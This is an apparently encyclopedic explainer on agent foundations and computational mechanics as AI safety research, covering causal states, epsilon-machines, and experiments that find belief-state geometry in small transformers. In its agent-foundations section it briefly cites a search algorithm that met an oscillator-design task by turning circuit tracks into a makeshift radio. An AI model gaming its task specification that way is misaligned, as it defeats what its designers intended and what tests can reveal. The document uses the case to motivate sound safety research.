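# Agent foundations and computational mechanics as approaches to AI safety

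## The two research programmes and the ideas they use

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they reason, where an agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve goals. Researchers pursue it to make very capable AI safe. Computational mechanics is a branch of physics that studies what any system must remember to predict a random process as well as possible. It had little to do with AI safety until the 2020s, when a few researchers began using it to predict what neural networks represent internally.

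Both programmes address the same problem. Developers learn how an AI system behaves mainly by testing it, but safety depends on what it will do in new cases, some of which may look nothing like the tests.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) reduces the problem to a toy case in which somebody needs a program that prints only 1s forever, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Suppose nobody can check the program by reading its code, as is often the case with the products of machine learning, so the only evidence is the run of 1s so far. A program only a line or two long can print 1 for a googol steps and then print 0. To be certain that a program of length L will never print a 0, an observer has to watch for as long as the slowest program of that length that eventually prints one. This waiting time is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows with L faster than any function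 a computer can calculate. Averaging over the programs does not help much, because their number is only exponential in L, and the waiting time divided by an exponential still outgrows every computable function.

The argument concerns certainty about arbitrary programs, but engineers reasonably trust many systems without certainty, and training does not pick programs at random. Still, the toy case suggests that better confidence might come from understanding the program, since the problem disappears for anyone who does. Agent foundations mostly tries to work out in advance what a trustworthy system would have to be like. The researchers who brought computational mechanics into AI safety want to interpret the network that training has already produced.

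### Agent foundations

The name "agent foundations" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a programme by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, then titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In July 2016 MIRI added "Agent Foundations" to the title to distinguish the programme from a second one on machine learning. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), from then on the research team would split its time about equally between the two.

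*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) asks how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make the agent cooperate while its programmers correct their inevitable early mistakes. As a real example of why testing falls short, the paper cites a search algorithm that Bird and Layzell described in 2002. The algorithm's task was to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this solution.

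Agent foundations researchers want a formal understanding of a system in addition to tests. By this they mean a precise statement of the problem the system is there to solve and an account of why this particular system should solve it. The account has to wait until the system exists, but they argue that the problem can be stated earlier. They use chess as an analogy. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which searches the whole tree of moves and replies and works backwards from the ends. Nobody can build the full tree, but without the idea of it there is little reason to trust a practical shortcut.

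For general intelligence, they proposed work on four such ideals: how an agent should model the world it is part of, make decisions, reason under uncertainty about logical facts it lacks the time to prove, and reason about agents smarter than itself. They also wanted to work on problems that nobody could safely hand over to an AI system.

Demski and Garrabrant, also at MIRI, later recast these topics around a single puzzle. Standard theories of rational choice place the agent outside its world, but any real agent is part of the world and smaller than it. They compare their work to science rather than engineering. They worry that the developers of some future system will be working with the wrong basic concepts, but they do not predict that the system will fail for lack of a particular theorem. People have long disputed whether this kind of research is a good way to reduce that risk.

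The field remains small. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications on behalf of the organisation Iliad for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third of its kind, with about 35 places. For the year to the end of November 2025, Shallow Review's *Theory* lists ten papers under agent foundations proper, ten on natural abstractions (concepts that different minds would share), nine on corrigibility (an agent's disposition to let its operators correct it or shut it down), six in an agenda that starts from learning theory, and four on whether an agent that modifies itself stays aligned.

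### Computational mechanics

In the 1970s physicists suspected that turbulence in fluids came from chaos, in which simple deterministic rules magnify tiny differences until prediction fails. They could not test this because they had no way to connect the abstract theory of chaotic motion to their data, a series of measurements from one point in the flow. Crutchfield (2017), in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, recounts how he and others learned around 1980 to reconstruct the geometry of the motion from the measurements alone. By 1987 they could sometimes estimate the equations of motion too, but only if they happened to choose a suitable family of equations. When the method failed, the result did not indicate where to look for a better family.

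Crutchfield wanted a description that did not depend on such a choice. He drew on automata theory, in which computer scientists classify abstract machines by the kind of memory they have, and published the result with Karl Young in 1989. Its central rule is "Do not distinguish histories that lead to the same predictions of the future." Crutchfield calls the resulting classes of histories causal states. He named the theory "computational mechanics" by contrast with statistical mechanics, because it deals with how a process stores and uses information. The theory is unrelated to the engineering discipline of the same name, in which engineers simulate mechanical systems on computers.

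Crutchfield wrote this history partly to answer a critic. *Some comments on computational mechanics, complexity measures, and all that* (2017) disputes who deserves the credit and points out that the field's main measure of complexity was already called "forecasting complexity" before Crutchfield renamed it. Crutchfield replies that later methods have largely superseded the early papers the critic attacks.

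Three people brought computational mechanics to AI safety. Adam Shai was a neuroscientist training rats on simple tasks when ChatGPT came out and upset his ideas about what intelligent behaviour requires. Paul Riechers was a physicist with a doctorate from Crutchfield's group. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, suggested to each of them that computational mechanics might apply to neural networks. In Filan's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, a 2024 interview, both recall doubting this because their theory was about systems that change over time, while the networks behind ChatGPT pass information once through a fixed stack of layers. Riechers changed his mind when he considered that the network takes in one token (a word or piece of a word) after another and has to change its prediction with each.

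The first result appeared in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024). Shai and Riechers founded a research organisation, Simplex, the same year. *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025) introduces Simplex as a grantee of the Astera Institute, a private research funder. By 2026 the two were more closely tied, and Astera's job advertisement *Research Scientist* describes the Simplex team as leading the safety part of the institute's programme on neuroscience and AI. Astera's *AI Safety* describes Simplex as the institute's largest AI safety effort, now extending its methods to frontier systems. Shai and Riechers also supervise newcomers through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

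### Probability and information

Bayes' rule specifies how an observer should revise probabilities given new evidence. Suppose a box holds a fair coin and a coin that lands heads three times in four, and somebody draws one at random and tosses it. Each coin starts with probability 1/2. The observer multiplies each probability by that coin's chance of producing the observed result, then rescales the products so that they add to one. After one head, the products are 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 for the biased coin and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for the fair coin, which rescale to 3/5 and 2/5. A second head raises the biased coin's probability to 9/13, or about 0.69.

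Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in units of bits. A toss of the fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a toss of the biased coin 0.81 bits, and a toss of a two-headed coin 0. The same quantity sets a limit on prediction. A language model in training pays a penalty at each step equal to −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Measured in bits on the biased coin, a predictor that always gives heads 1/2 pays 1 bit per toss on average. One that gives heads 3/4 pays 0.81, and no predictor can do better.

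A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a process that moves between unseen states at random and emits a visible symbol at each step. Shai and Riechers's standard illustration is the Zero-One-Random process, which has three states. The first state always emits 0 and leads to the second, the second always emits 1 and leads to the third, and the third emits 0 or 1 with equal chance and leads back to the first. An observer who knows these rules but has just started watching gives each state probability 1/3. If a 1 appears, it was either the fixed 1 or a random one, and the fixed one is twice as likely, so by Bayes' rule the process is now in the third state with probability 2/3 and in the first with probability 1/3. If another 1 follows, the observer knows that the process is back in its first state and that the next symbol must be 0, because only a fixed 1 followed by a random 1 can produce that pair.

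### Looking inside a network

The transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. It keeps a vector, a list of numbers, at each token position. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes it as alternating two kinds of layer. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, and perceptron layers transform what is at a single position. Every layer reads from the vector and adds its output to it, and this running total is called the residual stream. For example, a transformer that has learned the Zero-One-Random process might be given the string 011. At the last position, the vector starts with little more than the fact that this symbol is a 1. Attention can add the fact that the previous symbol was also a 1, and the final layer can compute from the two facts that 0 comes next.

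To test whether a network represents some quantity, researchers fit a linear probe. They collect many activation vectors a, each paired with the known value b of the quantity, and find the matrix W and offset c that bring Wa + c as close as possible to b. The usual score is R², which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average. If the true values are 0, 0.5 and 1 and the probe returns 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the total squared error is 0.02 for the probe and 0.5 for the average, so R² is 0.96.

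A probe with enough dimensions can fit almost anything, so its score means little unless it holds on data not used to fit the probe. Shai and colleagues fitted one of their probes on a fifth of the data and checked it on the rest. Even a high score on fresh data shows only that the information is present in linear form, and later layers may not use it.

Fitting a probe requires knowing beforehand what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can search without that knowledge. In a July 2025 progress report, Simplex explains that SAEs rest on the assumption that a network represents many more features than it has neurons, and can do so because only a few are active at any time. For instance, three features can share a plane if their directions lie 120 degrees apart and no two are active together. An SAE is a small network that learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation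 vector as a sum of a few of them. Its training penalises both errors in the rewriting and the use of many directions at once. In the plane example, an SAE with three directions to learn should find the three features.

### Three kinds of answer

Some of the results in the two programmes are theorems about ideal systems. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved that, under fairly mild statistical conditions, a process has exactly one smallest optimal predictor, whose memory consists of the causal states. No later experiment can overturn this result, but it does not guarantee that training will produce an optimal predictor, or anything near one. The Busy Beaver argument and much of what agent foundations has established are also theorems with the same limitation.

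Other results are predictions confirmed in small trained networks. Shai and colleagues wrote down an HMM with three hidden states and calculated how an ideal observer's probabilities for those states would change as symbols came in. Plotted as points, the probabilities form an intricate fractal inside a triangle. They then trained a transformer on the symbols alone and, using a linear probe, found very nearly the same fractal in its 64-dimensional residual stream. This is strong evidence about that network, because the researchers had built the process themselves and knew the correct probabilities for every input, and such an odd shape is unlikely to appear by chance. It is unclear how far the result carries over to a model trained on human writing, and Shai told Filan that getting from the theory to the largest models would take "an enormous amount of work".

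Findings in large models bear directly on the systems people use, but they are the hardest to interpret. Nobody wrote the process that generates English text, so nobody can list its hidden states or calculate the correct probabilities for them. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses SAEs to look for similar shapes in a language model, but the hidden variables of ordinary prose have no labels, so a triangle among the activations could encode probabilities over three hidden states or arise for some other reason.

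## Causal states: what a predictor has to remember

A predictor usually doesn't need most of what it has seen to predict what comes next. In the golden mean process, for example, a 0 is always followed by a 1, and a 1 is followed by a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. Earlier symbols make no difference, so a predictor only has to remember the last one.

Causal states extend this idea to any process. Two pasts x and x′ are equivalent when they give the same probability to every possible future:

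x ~ x′ if and only if P(future | x) = P(future | x′)

Each class of equivalent pasts is one causal state. The golden mean process has two. State A contains the pasts that end in 1, and state B contains the pasts that end in 0.

"Future" here means the whole future, because two pasts can give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for longer sequences. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes a process that emits two fair coin tosses and then a third symbol, which is 1 if the tosses differed and 0 if they matched. The second toss is fair whatever the first one was, so a predictor that has seen only the first toss needs to remember it to forecast the next two symbols together, but not to forecast the next one alone.

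The epsilon-machine consists of the causal states and the probabilities of moving between them. For each state, it specifies the probability of each symbol and the state that follows that symbol. The current state and the next symbol always determine a single next state. If two pasts give the same probabilities for every future, that includes the futures that begin with 1, so they still give the same probabilities after a 1 appears. Researchers call a machine with this property unifilar. A predictor using such a machine can update its memory from the current state and the new symbol, without going back to the raw past.

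### Why nothing smaller predicts as well

Shalizi and Crutchfield compare the causal states with every other way of sorting pasts into classes. Each way of sorting gives a predictor that stores only which class the past belongs to. The predictor's size is the entropy of its classes, roughly the average number of bits needed to record the current class. For the causal states, this entropy is the statistical complexity, C.

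The first theorem is that a predictor that knows only the current causal state can forecast the future as well as one that knows the whole past. This follows almost directly from the definition, because all the pasts in a causal state give the same forecast. No other way of sorting pasts into classes allows better predictions, because a predictor works out the class from the past and so cannot gain information that the past lacks.

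The second theorem is that no equally good predictor is smaller. Suppose a predictor puts pasts from two different causal states into one class. Its forecast for that class is a mixture of two different distributions, and a mixture is more uncertain than its component distributions are on average. In the golden mean process, a predictor that lumps A and B together has to give 1 a probability of 2/3 every time, so its average uncertainty about the next symbol rises from 0.667 bits to 0.918. A predictor that does as well as the causal states can therefore only subdivide them, for instance by remembering the last three symbols when one is enough. Its class then determines the causal state. Since a quantity never has more entropy than the one that determines it, the entropy of the predictor's classes is at least C.

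The third theorem, uniqueness, follows in one more step. If the rival's entropy is exactly C, its classes carry no information beyond the causal state, so the causal state determines the rival's class as well. The two predictors therefore have the same classes under different labels, except on a set of pasts with total probability zero.

The argument about blends is the most relevant to interpretability. It implies that any optimal memory of the past, whatever its form, contains enough information to recover the causal state. The memory may also contain much more, so the theorems give no reason to expect a network to store the causal states as a tidy list.

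The theorems concern prediction of the entire future, but developers train language models to predict one token at a time. A predictor that only had to get the next few symbols right could sometimes merge causal states and save memory. Riechers told Filan that optimal next-token prediction nevertheless implies optimal prediction of the whole future, because the model has to make every later prediction too. If it discards the first coin toss in the example above, it does no worse on the second symbol but fails on the third. This argument is convincing for a system that carries its memory forward from step to step. But a transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it could in principle recover the toss later, and the argument does not prove that its activations must distinguish the causal states at every position.

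### Three measures, with worked examples

The entropy rate, h, is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains for an observer who knows the whole past. It is the lowest average loss any predictor can reach. The epsilon-machine makes h easy to calculate, because h is the entropy of the next symbol in each causal state, averaged over the states.

Excess entropy, E, is the information the past carries about the future. More exactly, it is the mutual information between them, meaning the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Everything the past has to do with the future passes through the causal state, so

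E = C − H(state | future)

where the last term is the uncertainty about the present state that would remain for somebody who could see the whole future. Since that term is never negative, E is at most C.

| Process | Rule | h (bits per symbol) | C (bits) | E (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 or 1 with equal chance | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating | 0 and 1 take turns | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Golden mean | Never two 0s in a row, otherwise a fair choice | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.252 |
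| Even | 1s come in blocks of even length, otherwise a fair choice | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.918 |

How random a process is does not determine how much memory is needed to predict it. The fair coin is as random as a binary process can be, but every past gives the same forecast, so it has a single causal state and a predictor needs no memory. The alternating process is perfectly predictable, but only for an observer who remembers which symbol came last.

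In the golden mean process, state A leads to B half the time and B always leads back to A, so the process spends 2/3 of its time in A and 1/3 in B. The next symbol has an entropy of 1 bit in A and 0 in B, which gives h = 2/3. The statistical complexity is the entropy of the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, or 0.918 bits. The excess entropy is the statistical complexity minus the average uncertainty about the present state that remains when the future is known. If the future begins with 0, the state must be A. If it begins with 1, which happens 2/3 of the time, A and B are equally likely, and later symbols don't help because the process is in A after that 1 in either case. The remaining uncertainty is therefore 2/3 of a bit, so E = 0.9183 − 0.6667 ≈ 0.252 bits.

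The even process also has two causal states. In state A it emits a 0 and stays, or emits a 1 and moves to B, with equal chance. In B it always emits the second 1 of the pair and returns to A. These are the same transition probabilities as before, so h and C are the same too. But here the future determines the present state, because an even number of 1s before the next 0 means A and an odd number means B. E therefore equals C, as Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2009) show in *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present*.

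The even process has only two states, but no finite window of past symbols is always enough to predict it. If the window contains a 0, the observer can count the 1s since then. If it contains only 1s, the observer cannot tell whether the next 1 would start a pair or finish one, and a run of 1s can be longer than any window. A two-state machine avoids this problem by tracking whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd.

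*Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* also interprets excess entropy as the total extra uncertainty an observer faces after losing track of the process. In the golden mean process, all 0.252 bits of it come with the first symbol, after which the observer knows the state. In the even process, the first symbol also carries 0.252 bits of extra uncertainty, but the remaining 0.667 bits are spread over later symbols in shrinking amounts, which makes excess entropy hard to measure from data. The paper's numerical estimate for the even process is 0.902 bits, slightly below the exact value of 0.918.

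An observer who doesn't yet know which state the process is in still makes forecasts, and these also correspond to causal states. Someone who starts watching the even process and sees a single 1 should consider A and B equally likely, and so give another 1 a probability of 3/4. After the first 0, the observer always knows the state. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls these temporary states of uncertainty transient, and the states that the process keeps returning to recurrent. The figures for C above count only the recurrent states.

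### Generators, summaries, programs and causes

Causal states often differ from the hidden states of the mechanism that produces the data, though the two are easy to confuse and coincide in the even process. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* gives an example with three hidden states, two of which behave identically and can be merged, leaving two. From the first, the process always emits a 0, then stays or moves to the second with equal chance. From the second, it either emits a 0 and stays or emits a 1 and returns to the first, with equal chance.

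After a 1, an observer knows that the process is in the first state. Each 0 that follows makes it more likely that the process has moved to the second. After n 0s since the last 1, the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is n/(2n + 2), which gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, approaching 1/2. These probabilities all differ, so each value of n is a separate causal state and there are infinitely many. The generator's two states have an entropy of 1 bit. The causal states have about 2.71 bits, even though the past contains only about 0.15 bits of information about the future.

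This does not contradict the minimality theorem, because the theorem compares ways of sorting pasts and the generator's state is not a function of the past. The process moves to the second state at random, and the symbols do not show whether it has moved. A predictor therefore has to track the probability of each hidden state, and these probabilities are its belief state. When a generator is not unifilar, its process typically has uncountably many causal states, according to *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020).

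In *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) compare generation and prediction to a chase in which a mouse only has to generate an erratic path, but a fox has to predict it. They worked out the smallest generator for every binary process in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, and found that it often needs less memory than the smallest predictor. In his interview with Filan, Riechers applied the comparison to language models, saying that a system trained to predict people has a harder task than one that only has to act like a person. This is right in the ideal limit, but it doesn't establish how close any trained model comes to that limit.

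In statistics, a sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that loses nothing relevant to the question at hand. Causal states are sufficient statistics for predicting the future, but so is the complete past, and so is any summary in between that keeps more than prediction requires. *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (2011) gives the example of a four-state machine for a process in which 1s alternate with random symbols. Knowing the machine's state is enough for optimal prediction, but the states form two pairs, and the states within each pair have identical futures. Merging each pair leaves the two causal states. Unlike the other sufficient statistics, causal states can be calculated from any sufficient statistic.

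Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, is a property of that one string, while statistical complexity depends on the probabilities of a whole process. A million fair coin tosses almost certainly have a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, but the process that generates them has a statistical complexity of zero. Statistical complexity can also be the larger of the two. The Thue–Morse sequence starts from 1 and grows by repeatedly replacing every 0 with 01 and every 1 with 10, giving 10, 1001, 10010110 and so on. A very short program can print as many of its digits as needed, yet its excess entropy is infinite, so its statistical complexity is infinite too. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, whereas computing statistical complexity takes only simple arithmetic for any process with a known finite epsilon-machine.

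Finally, "causal" has a weak meaning in "causal state". Shalizi and Crutchfield take it from Hume, for whom one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first, and they loosen this to allow for probabilities. The definition does not cover what would happen if somebody intervened. A falling barometer may put an observer in a causal state in which a storm is likely, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm. The theory works just as well in reverse, grouping futures by what they imply about the past. Ellison and colleagues give an example with three forward causal states, which have an entropy of 1.52 bits, and four backward ones, which have an entropy of 1.85 bits. If causal states were causes in the ordinary sense, the backward ones would be causes that come after their effects. It is safer to think of causal states as what an observer needs for a particular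 prediction task.

### What the theorems assume

The proofs assume that the exact probability of every string of every length is known. They also assume that symbols and time steps are discrete, that predictions use only the process's own past, and that the process is stationary, meaning its statistics do not change over time.

The exact probabilities of short strings may be enough to identify a machine. Wieczyński (2026), in *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries*, considers machines whose state an observer can determine from some finite string. In the even process, the string 0 shows that the process is in A, and 01 shows that it is in B. He proves that two such machines must be identical if they agree on the probabilities of all strings up to a certain length. That length depends on how many symbols it takes to identify each state and to tell two states apart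 by their futures. For one family of processes with a memory of ten symbols, his bound is 22 symbols, compared with 2,047 from the older general formula. The lower bound still requires exact probabilities for about four million strings, and the theorem does not show how to estimate them from data.

Ordinary text is not stationary, because the opening of a document has different statistics from its middle. Shalizi and Crutchfield thought that most of their results would extend formally to processes that change over time, but were unsure how meaningful the extensions would be. Riechers says in the Filan interview that the epsilon-machine matters less for neural networks than updating beliefs from one token to the next, which does not require stationarity. On this view, the recurrent causal states are a special case, perhaps relevant to a model far into a book.

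The number of causal states may also be infinite, as it is in the two-state example above. For language, some evidence suggests that even the entropy of the states is infinite. Ellison and colleagues cite earlier work in which the excess entropy of text grows roughly as the square root of the number of characters, with no sign of a limit. If the growth continues indefinitely, C must also be infinite, and no system with finite memory can predict text optimally. But they also warn that estimates of excess entropy converge so slowly, even for very simple processes, that many published figures are doubtful, so the observed growth is at best suggestive.

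Perhaps the theory's most serious idealisation is that it does not penalise the use of memory or computation. One process that Ruebeck and colleagues study is a coin whose next result differs from the last with probability p. At p = 0.5 it is a fair coin with C = 0. At any other value strictly between 0 and 1, the last result matters and C is a full bit, however slight the effect. At p = 0.45, that bit of memory reduces the average loss by only 0.007 bits per symbol. An optimal predictor has to keep it, but a network with limited memory might do better to use the space for something else.

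Some researchers have studied this trade-off using rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how much accuracy is possible with a given amount of memory. They ask how to compress the causal states while losing as little predictive power as possible. Riechers named Sarah Marzen as one of them, and in 2024 called the subject underdeveloped.

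## Belief states and the shapes found in small transformers

A belief state is an observer's probability distribution over the hidden states of a process, given the symbols seen so far. Like a causal state, it contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future. Because each belief state is a list of numbers, researchers can plot it as a point, calculate the shape the points should form, and look for that shape in a network's activations.

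To update a belief, the observer needs one matrix for each symbol. The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. If the current belief is the row vector η, then after the symbol x it becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where 1 stands for a column of ones. The numerator gives each state the total probability of reaching it while emitting x. The denominator is the overall probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule for a hidden state that moves at every step.

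### A predictor with more states than its source

The Zero-One-Random process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three states, Z, O and R, are named after what they emit. Before the first symbol, an observer gives each state probability 1/3.

Suppose the first symbol is 0. It was either the fixed 0, which leaves the process in O, or a random 0, which leaves it in Z. The fixed 0 is twice as likely, so the belief is 2/3 for O and 1/3 for Z. Z never emits a 1, so if a 1 follows, the observer knows that the process was in O and is now in R.

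A 1 followed by a 0 is less informative. After the 1, the process is in R with probability 2/3 and Z with probability 1/3. R emits a 0 half the time and Z always does, so the 0 is equally likely to have come from either state. The process is now in Z or O with probability 1/2 each.

| Symbols seen | Z | O | R | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
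| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 01 or 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 00 or 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 before any symbol has been seen, after 01, and after 10. The beliefs in these three cases still differ, because they give different odds for the symbol after next.

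The seven beliefs and the transitions between them form the mixed-state presentation of the process, which is itself an HMM with the beliefs as its hidden states. From belief η, the symbol x appears with probability ηT⁽ˣ⁾1 and leads to the belief η′ given by the update rule. In this example, the observer passes through some of the four uncertain beliefs, knows the state after at most three symbols, and then cycles through the three certain beliefs.

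Three states are enough to generate the process, because the generator is always in one particular state and doesn't need to represent uncertainty. A predictor that starts without knowing the state needs seven belief states. The extra ones represent its uncertainty at each stage of working out which state the generator is in.

A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, the simplex for three outcomes. Each corner represents certainty about one state, the centre represents equal probability for all three, and points on an edge represent beliefs in which one state has zero probability. The belief geometry of the Zero-One-Random process consists of the three corners, the centre and three points on the edges.

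### Why a network might contain this geometry

A network in training receives only symbols, and infinitely many HMMs can produce the same symbols with the same probabilities. It may therefore seem odd to expect the network to represent beliefs about the hidden states of the particular HMM the researchers chose.

Part of the answer is a formula in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), which gives the probability of any future string w as ηT⁽ʷ⁾1, where η is the belief and T⁽ʷ⁾ is the product of the matrices for the symbols in w. Every forecast is therefore a linear function of the belief, and nearby beliefs give similar forecasts. If the HMM has no superfluous states, a linear map also recovers the belief from a large enough set of forecasts. The last two columns of the table above, for example, are enough to recover the three probabilities for Z, O and R. A linear probe therefore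 can't distinguish a belief about hidden states from a set of forecasts that reaches far enough ahead. Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent the geometry of the smallest HMM that generates the data, whichever HMM the researchers used.

Since a transformer can look back at earlier tokens, the theorems about causal states do not prove that it must contain this information at every position. Shai and colleagues hypothesized that the information must be present somewhere across the layers at each position, which needed to be tested by experiment. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) uses "belief state" more broadly, for any summary of the past that suffices to predict the future, and points out that next-token training does not guarantee such a summary in a transformer's final layer.

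### The Mess3 experiment

Shai and colleagues first published their result as a blog post in April 2024 and presented the full paper at the NeurIPS conference that December. Their main test used Mess3, a process Marzen and Crutchfield had defined some years earlier. Mess3 has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C, one for each state. At each step, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 for each. It then emits the symbol of the resulting state with probability 0.85 or one of the other two symbols, with probability 0.075 for each.

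An observer who starts with equal probabilities for the three states and sees an A moves to the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the first probability to about 0.97. The sequence AB instead leads to roughly (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), and BA leads to roughly (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). Any state can emit any symbol, so the observer never becomes certain, and longer strings keep producing new beliefs.

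These beliefs form a fractal because each symbol applies its own fixed map to the triangle. The map for A squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted one near the A corner, and the maps for B and C do the same near their own corners. The set of reachable beliefs therefore consists of three squeezed copies of itself, each of which consists of three smaller copies, and so on.

The researchers trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next symbol in ten-symbol strings. Training took a million steps, each using 64 new strings. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the correct beliefs from the final layer's residual stream, using every possible input. In the plane given by the probe, the activations nearly formed the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, or an error of roughly 0.02 in a probability.

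They ran several controls. First, they repeated the fit at earlier stages of training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the probe error was lower when the network predicted better, so the architecture alone had not produced the detail. To check for overfitting, they fitted the probe on a random 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. They repeated this a thousand times, and the error hardly changed. Finally, they kept the points of the fractal but shuffled which input belonged to which point. If a linear map from 64 dimensions could produce any shape, the probe should still have reproduced the fractal, but it sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

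### A second process, with its geometry spread over several layers

The second test used the process from the last section that emits two fair coin tosses and then a third symbol showing whether they differed. Shai and colleagues call it Random-Random-XOR. It has five hidden states and 36 belief states. Many of the belief states give the same odds for the next symbol, so the process is a better test of whether a network keeps information that matters only for later symbols.

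The probe failed on every individual layer, including the final one, but it recovered the 36 beliefs when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. They had expected the final layer to lose some distinctions, since it only has to produce the odds for the next symbol, and beliefs that agree on those odds can merge there. The theory does not determine how the information should be divided among the earlier layers.

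They also measured the distance between every pair of beliefs the probe recovered. These distances matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-symbol forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. For Mess3, they matched both sets of distances well.

This is evidence of information beyond the next symbol, though it is weaker than it appears from the two figures. The researchers fitted the probe to the true beliefs, so a successful fit should produce a high first figure, and the low second figure then follows from the process itself. The joined vector also has at least 256 dimensions, while there are only 2,046 binary strings of up to ten symbols, so there is more room for overfitting than with Mess3. The paper reports held-out and shuffled-label checks only for Mess3.

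Both processes are tiny. Later experiments use data closer to ordinary text. For example, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hides an eight-state variable in a generated corpus.

### How surprising is the fractal?

Some early readers thought the pictures made the result look more striking than it was. Bayes' rule applied to Mess3 produces a fractal no matter what does the calculation, so any network that encodes the three probabilities linearly will display one. On this view, the experiment discovered only that the network encodes the probabilities linearly.

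A critic called the fractal an artefact of the visualisation. Shai replied that the team had chosen Mess3 because its fractal made for a demanding prediction. A plain linear projection of the residual stream produces the shape, so the plotting method adds nothing to it. He also pointed out that a network representing only the generator would have produced three equally spaced points. The critic then withdrew the comment.

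The readers were right that the finding is the linear encoding, but training did not have to produce it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand at a 2024 hackathon. It solves the Random-Random-XOR task perfectly without representing the belief geometry linearly. So it is an empirical fact that training finds a linear solution. At the same hackathon, Keenan Pepper found the belief geometry in recurrent networks too, so it is not unique to transformers.

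A more serious objection is that in Mess3 the beliefs can be read off the next-symbol probabilities. If the observer gives the A state probability a, the rules of the process make the chance that the next symbol is A

0.114 + 0.659a

and the same holds for B and C. The three forecasts are a shrunken copy of the three beliefs, so a network that computed nothing except the odds for the next symbol would contain the same fractal. The blog post had presented the result as evidence that transformers track distinctions beyond the next token. Mess3 cannot support that claim, which rests on Random-Random-XOR.

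Shai has largely accepted this. About 600 days after he and his colleagues published their blog post, he wrote in a review of it that he should have included the Random-Random-XOR experiments, because they test the claim more directly. He added that a team at Simplex was trying to find faults in the theory, partly by separating what networks represent about the next token from what they represent about the far future.

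The Mess3 result still goes slightly beyond what the training objective requires. The last step of a transformer applies a linear map to its final vector to get scores, then exponentiates and rescales the scores to get probabilities. Prediction therefore requires the logarithms of the probabilities to be linear in that vector, but in the Mess3 result the probabilities themselves are linear in it.

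### Whether training put it there

A probe can also succeed on information that the network never had to learn. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on HMMs with four hidden states and fitted probes to their beliefs. The R² on fresh data ranged from 0.78 to 0.93, depending on how clearly the symbols revealed the state. But probes on untrained networks with the same design did almost exactly as well, and probes on a list of the last four symbols did as well or better. This is probably because beliefs about these HMMs depend mostly on the last few symbols, and even networks with random weights preserve information about those symbols.

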